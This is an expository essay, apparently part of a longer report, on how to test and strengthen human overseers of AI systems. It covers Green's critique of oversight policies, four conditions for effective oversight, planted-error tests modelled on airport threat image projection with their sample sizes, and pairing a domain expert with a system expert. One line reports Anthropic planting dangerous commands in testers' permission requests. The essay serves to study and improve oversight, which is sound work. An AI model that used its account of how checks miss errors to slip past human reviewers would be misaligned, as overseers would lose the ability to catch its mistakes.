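Tests of AI overseers could easily share a weakness of pilots' checks. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) reports an experiment in which 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies that regular training and testing must include. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when an emergency arose in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied a good deal when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Pilots who know what is coming can pass a check by carrying out a memorised response, without first recognising the problem. An overseer's job is mostly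 to recognise problems, so a scheduled examination full of obvious errors would test the wrong skill.

### Do oversight rules ask for something people can't do?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight they require. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which encourages governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who was supposed to be in charge.

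Green proposes moving the main check from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, since operators have caught errors by automated systems in several studies, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. They describe a promising design in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it without human input. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and on some tasks people choose more accurately from the set than when they can pick any answer.

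Imperfect oversight can also be better than none. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and overseers correct 30 of them but wrongly overrule 20 correct decisions, leaving 90 errors. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the overseers prevented ten errors at the cost of their salaries. But if the agency would not have adopted the algorithm without the reassurance of having overseers, the example does not refute Green's argument, because the 90 errors should then be compared with the errors made under the old procedure.

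Institutional review still depends on human judgement, but of an easier kind. Reviewers can take weeks to study error rates over thousands of cases, while an individual overseer may have minutes for one. Green has more recently commented that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

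The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Green objects to relying on oversight without evidence that it works, and a good test of overseers would supply some of that evidence. If most candidates failed, the agency would learn that its plan was unsafe before using it on the public.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Such a test needs a definition of success. Sterz and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they define an effective overseer as one who meets four conditions:

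- Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which requires staying alert.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

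They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is responsible for the outcome and wants to do the job properly. Domain expertise can improve epistemic access, but it is not itself a condition.

The AI Act's wording roughly covers the first three conditions. "Authority" provides causal power, "competence" and "training" provide knowledge, and awareness of automation bias should help with self-control. The wording does less to ensure good intentions, which can go wrong even in well-meaning people. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both choose the best candidates and check an AI system for unfairness. If correcting the unfairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason not to correct it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests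 that making the work motivating and satisfying could encourage better intentions, though design can do little when people have conflicting interests.

The conditions also expose a problem in Utah's pilot. Every prescription goes out under a named physician's licence, and Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* notes that federal law requires a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. But from the second stage on, no physician sees a prescription before the system issues it. The named physician may be legally answerable for a decision they did not know about and could not prevent. Later review gives the physician some causal power because it can stop a harmful treatment, but often only after the patient has started using it.

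People who oversee a system without a meaningful choice may feel less involved in what it does. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. If naming a physician is meant to make someone careful, the physician probably needs a real opportunity to intervene.

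### Testing overseers with planted errors

Airports already test security screeners during their normal work. Software called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional if they stopped the bag, or that they missed a threat if they let the bag through. Supervisors get a record of how each screener performs, and EU rules allow such software to be part of screeners' regular training.

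An AI overseer could be tested in a similar way. A hospital might occasionally replace a program's correct reading of a scan with a wrong one and record whether the radiologist objects. The software would have to reveal the swap before the report reached anyone who might act on it. Anthropic used essentially this method when it inserted dangerous commands into its testers' permission requests.

The test should count both the right outputs a person accepts and the wrong ones they catch, as research on reliance does. But it does not need to measure how the person performs without the system, because a hospital choosing an overseer need not care whether a radiologist caught an error by knowing more or by deferring less to the system.

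#### How many errors would a test need?

Luck has a large effect on scores in a short test. If a person catches 80 percent of errors in the long run, a test with 61 planted errors would measure that rate to within about 10 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 planted errors. With 61 errors and a pass mark of 80 percent, someone whose true rate is only 75 percent would still pass about one time in five.

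Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) reached a similar conclusion about airports in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. They recommend combining each screener's results over enough images to be reliable, using a large, representative collection of threats, and adjusting for how hard each threat is to spot. A knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag, for example, is harder to see than a pistol lying flat in an empty one.

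A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would see 61 planted errors in about three months if one were added each day. At the $10 per patient that Agarwal and colleagues assumed, reading the 61 extra scans would cost about $600. Preparing them would probably cost more, because experts must establish the right answer and make the wrong one believable. A new version of the program might make different errors and require new cases.

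#### Would the results apply to real errors?

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, even if it is just as visible. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. Volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did. A test in which half the outputs are wrong would therefore overstate how well overseers catch rare errors at work.

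Spreading the planted errors over months of ordinary work reduces this problem. It may also improve performance, because overseers see errors more often and learn immediately when they miss one. But they may not perform as well once the employer stops planting errors. Frequent planted errors could also make people too suspicious of a good system, which is another reason to count the correct outputs they reject.

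Making the tests realistic is harder. Screeners could learn to recognise inserted images of guns, and radiologists could learn which wrong readings their hospital tends to plant. The best source of test cases is probably the system's own past mistakes. But a new system has few of these, and the most dangerous failure may be one that has never occurred, so a good score shows only that a person can catch familiar errors.

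Airport security shows that when only one part of a job is measured, the rest can still fail often. American airports had used threat image projection to test X-ray screeners for years when, in 2015, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. These attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, so they don't show that X-ray screeners miss 96 percent of threats.

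Planted errors mainly test knowledge and alertness, Sterz's second and third conditions. A hospital can check causal power by having an overseer stop the system during a drill. No such test reliably reveals intentions, because a person who intends to let certain errors pass can still catch the planted ones. Staff may also resent being deceived, especially if they could lose their jobs over a few misses, so it would be wise to tell them in advance that planted errors occur.

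### Pairing a domain expert with a system expert

An organisation could use two people instead of looking for one who knows both the subject and the system. A radiologist would judge the scans, and an engineer who has studied the program would know where it tends to fail.

The engineer could help most by choosing which scans the radiologist checks. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong, 12 of them among the 100 scans from an old type of scanner. The radiologist has time to examine only 100 scans closely and recognises 90 percent of the errors in them. In a random selection, the radiologist would catch 1.8 errors on average. If the engineer picked the old scanner's images instead, the average would be 10.8. This advantage depends on the engineer being right about where the errors are, and the eight errors in the other scans would still go unexamined.

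There is little direct evidence on pairs of overseers with different expertise, such as a radiologist and an engineer, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In Skitka's research, pairs of students did no better than students working alone, but both members of each pair had the same knowledge. Medical professionals and AI systems complemented each other when researchers combined their diagnoses. A radiologist and an engineer might do the same, but the researchers' method involved no discussion.

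Discussion can make a pair's judgments worse when one member knows much more than the other. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people detect a faint visual signal and settle their disagreements by talking. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member alone, but pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member alone. An engineer who can't read a scan should therefore not have an equal say in what it shows. The engineer and the person who can read it will probably do better with separate jobs, as in the example of the old scanner.

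Utah already divides the work roughly this way. Physicians review individual prescriptions, while independent technical auditors and academic health organisations examine the system's decision logs and try to break its safeguards. The AI Act's two-person rule, by contrast, requires both people to have the necessary competence but does not require them to have different kinds of expertise.

A trial could compare a radiologist working alone, two radiologists, a radiologist with an engineer, and a radiologist who has read the engineer's one-page list of known faults. Each would face the same planted errors and have the same total working time. If the list helped as much as the engineer did, hospitals could get most of the benefit without paying a second person.
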